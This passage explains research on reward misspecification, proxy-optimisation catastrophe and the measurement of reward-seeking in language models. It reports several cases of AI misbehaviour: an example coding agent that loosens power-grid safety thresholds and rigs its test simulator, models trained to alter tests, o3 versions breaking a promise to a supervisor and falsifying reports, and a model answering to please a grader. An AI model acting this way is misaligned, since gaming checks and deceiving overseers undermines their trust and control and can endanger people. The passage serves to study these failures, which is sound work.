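Most of the losses in the table were limited, and the developers could retrain or replace the model. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish such losses from catastrophes, using two reference points. The *baseline value* is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is what they can expect from a course of events unrelated to their preferences.

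The baseline is normally much higher, because people have spent a long time improving their surroundings. In the computer game Minecraft, the baseline might be a city that players have built and continue to improve, and the orthogonal value that of a world filled with random blocks. A loss is catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if

expected value ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

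In one small simulated world, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that lowers the expected value to 3.9 has removed half of the baseline value, so η is 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase also leaves people worse off than the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the gap between the baseline and the orthogonal value.

An agent that worked against people's preferences could do worse than the orthogonal value. The reversed reward pushed GPT-2 toward doing this. The other faulty rewards in the table were either at least partly related to what the designers wanted or random.

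In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the same three researchers give conditions under which optimising a proxy leads to catastrophe. The conditions are that the designers fix the proxy in advance, the proxy scores only outcomes, and the agent is capable enough to find the policy with the highest expected score. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid and earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be very unlikely to do either, so the danger comes from the coding agent's competence.

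Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ D / p

The number p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome when aiming for it. If p is small, the proxy needs to identify many good alternatives in case the first ones are impossible. D is a KL divergence that measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of optimising an unrelated reward.

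How much information the proxy needs depends heavily on the numbers. If the threshold is 0.5 and an unrelated reward gives about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. With p at one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is little data by the standards of language models, but the theorem gives only a minimum, so the proxy may need more. Marklund and colleagues are much more pessimistic because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

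The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension allows perfect generalisation within known groups of outcomes but none between groups. Reward models generalise imperfectly across all kinds of answers, so neither version describes them well.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount. This resembles the benefit of stopping early in the reward-model experiments. Marklund and colleagues leave open what happens when a system runs with fixed weights after training, as most language models do. Such a system no longer searches for the highest proxy reward, though it might still behave as if it did.

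### Whether reward becomes a goal

Researchers also disagree about whether a policy trained on a reward comes to pursue reward itself. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward reinforces habits and need not become a goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Turner's essay for the point that a model can consistently earn high rewards without representing the concept of reward.

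The policy-gradient update is consistent with Turner's view, because the policy may never receive the reward as an input. For example, training could reinforce the boat's circling even if the policy had no representation of the score.

Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal either. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it didn't know at first. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, even though it kept receiving negative rewards.

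This agent could observe the rewards it received. If it had learned to pursue reward, it should have stopped following the bot and looked for another order. The experiment therefore illustrates Turner's point well, though only for one fairly simple agent.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of ability. It did worse when it followed the wrong bot, because it collected negative rewards that it could mostly have avoided by doing nothing.

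Training can't separate two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, because they earn the same rewards and so the same advantages. In another of Shah and colleagues' simulations, an agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned nothing. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters and did not make this mistake.

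Knowing which answers a faulty grader rewarded also isn't enough to predict what the model will do in a new situation. Anthropic's models went from cheating to other misconduct, while Yudelson and Ivanov's models mostly did not.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether language models come to follow their graders. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. This differs from reward hacking, such as skipping difficult tests, which a model may do out of habit without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeking model may also behave well if the grader rewards good behaviour.

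Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader and the developer want the same thing. The researchers therefore create a conflict. They write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style and users prefer the opposite. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

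gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers trained the preferences into the model instead of stating them in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise such a statement as a test. They included an opposing party because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference often inferred that the others shared it.

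To check the method, the researchers trained one version of GPT-OSS 120B to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

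They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The average gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

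The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
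| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The main change was the drop to 9%, which happened even though those documents described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

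Training on cheating also increased reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks until they learned to alter the tests. With this training, the average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The invented documents never mentioned the specific cheats these models used, so the models had probably learned something broader than those cheats.

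These findings are consistent with Turner's claim that reward need not become a goal. A tendency to work out what the grader wants can itself be a habit that training reinforces, because it earns rewards on many tasks. If a model has only learned a particular trick, correcting the reward should make the trick less common. A reward-seeking model may also behave well after the correction, but only where it expects a grader to reward good behaviour.

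*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, describes a case in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Awareness alone doesn't show that the model acted on it.

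The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If the method detected no reward-seeking in a new model, they could not easily tell whether the model lacked the tendency or had failed to apply what the documents taught it.
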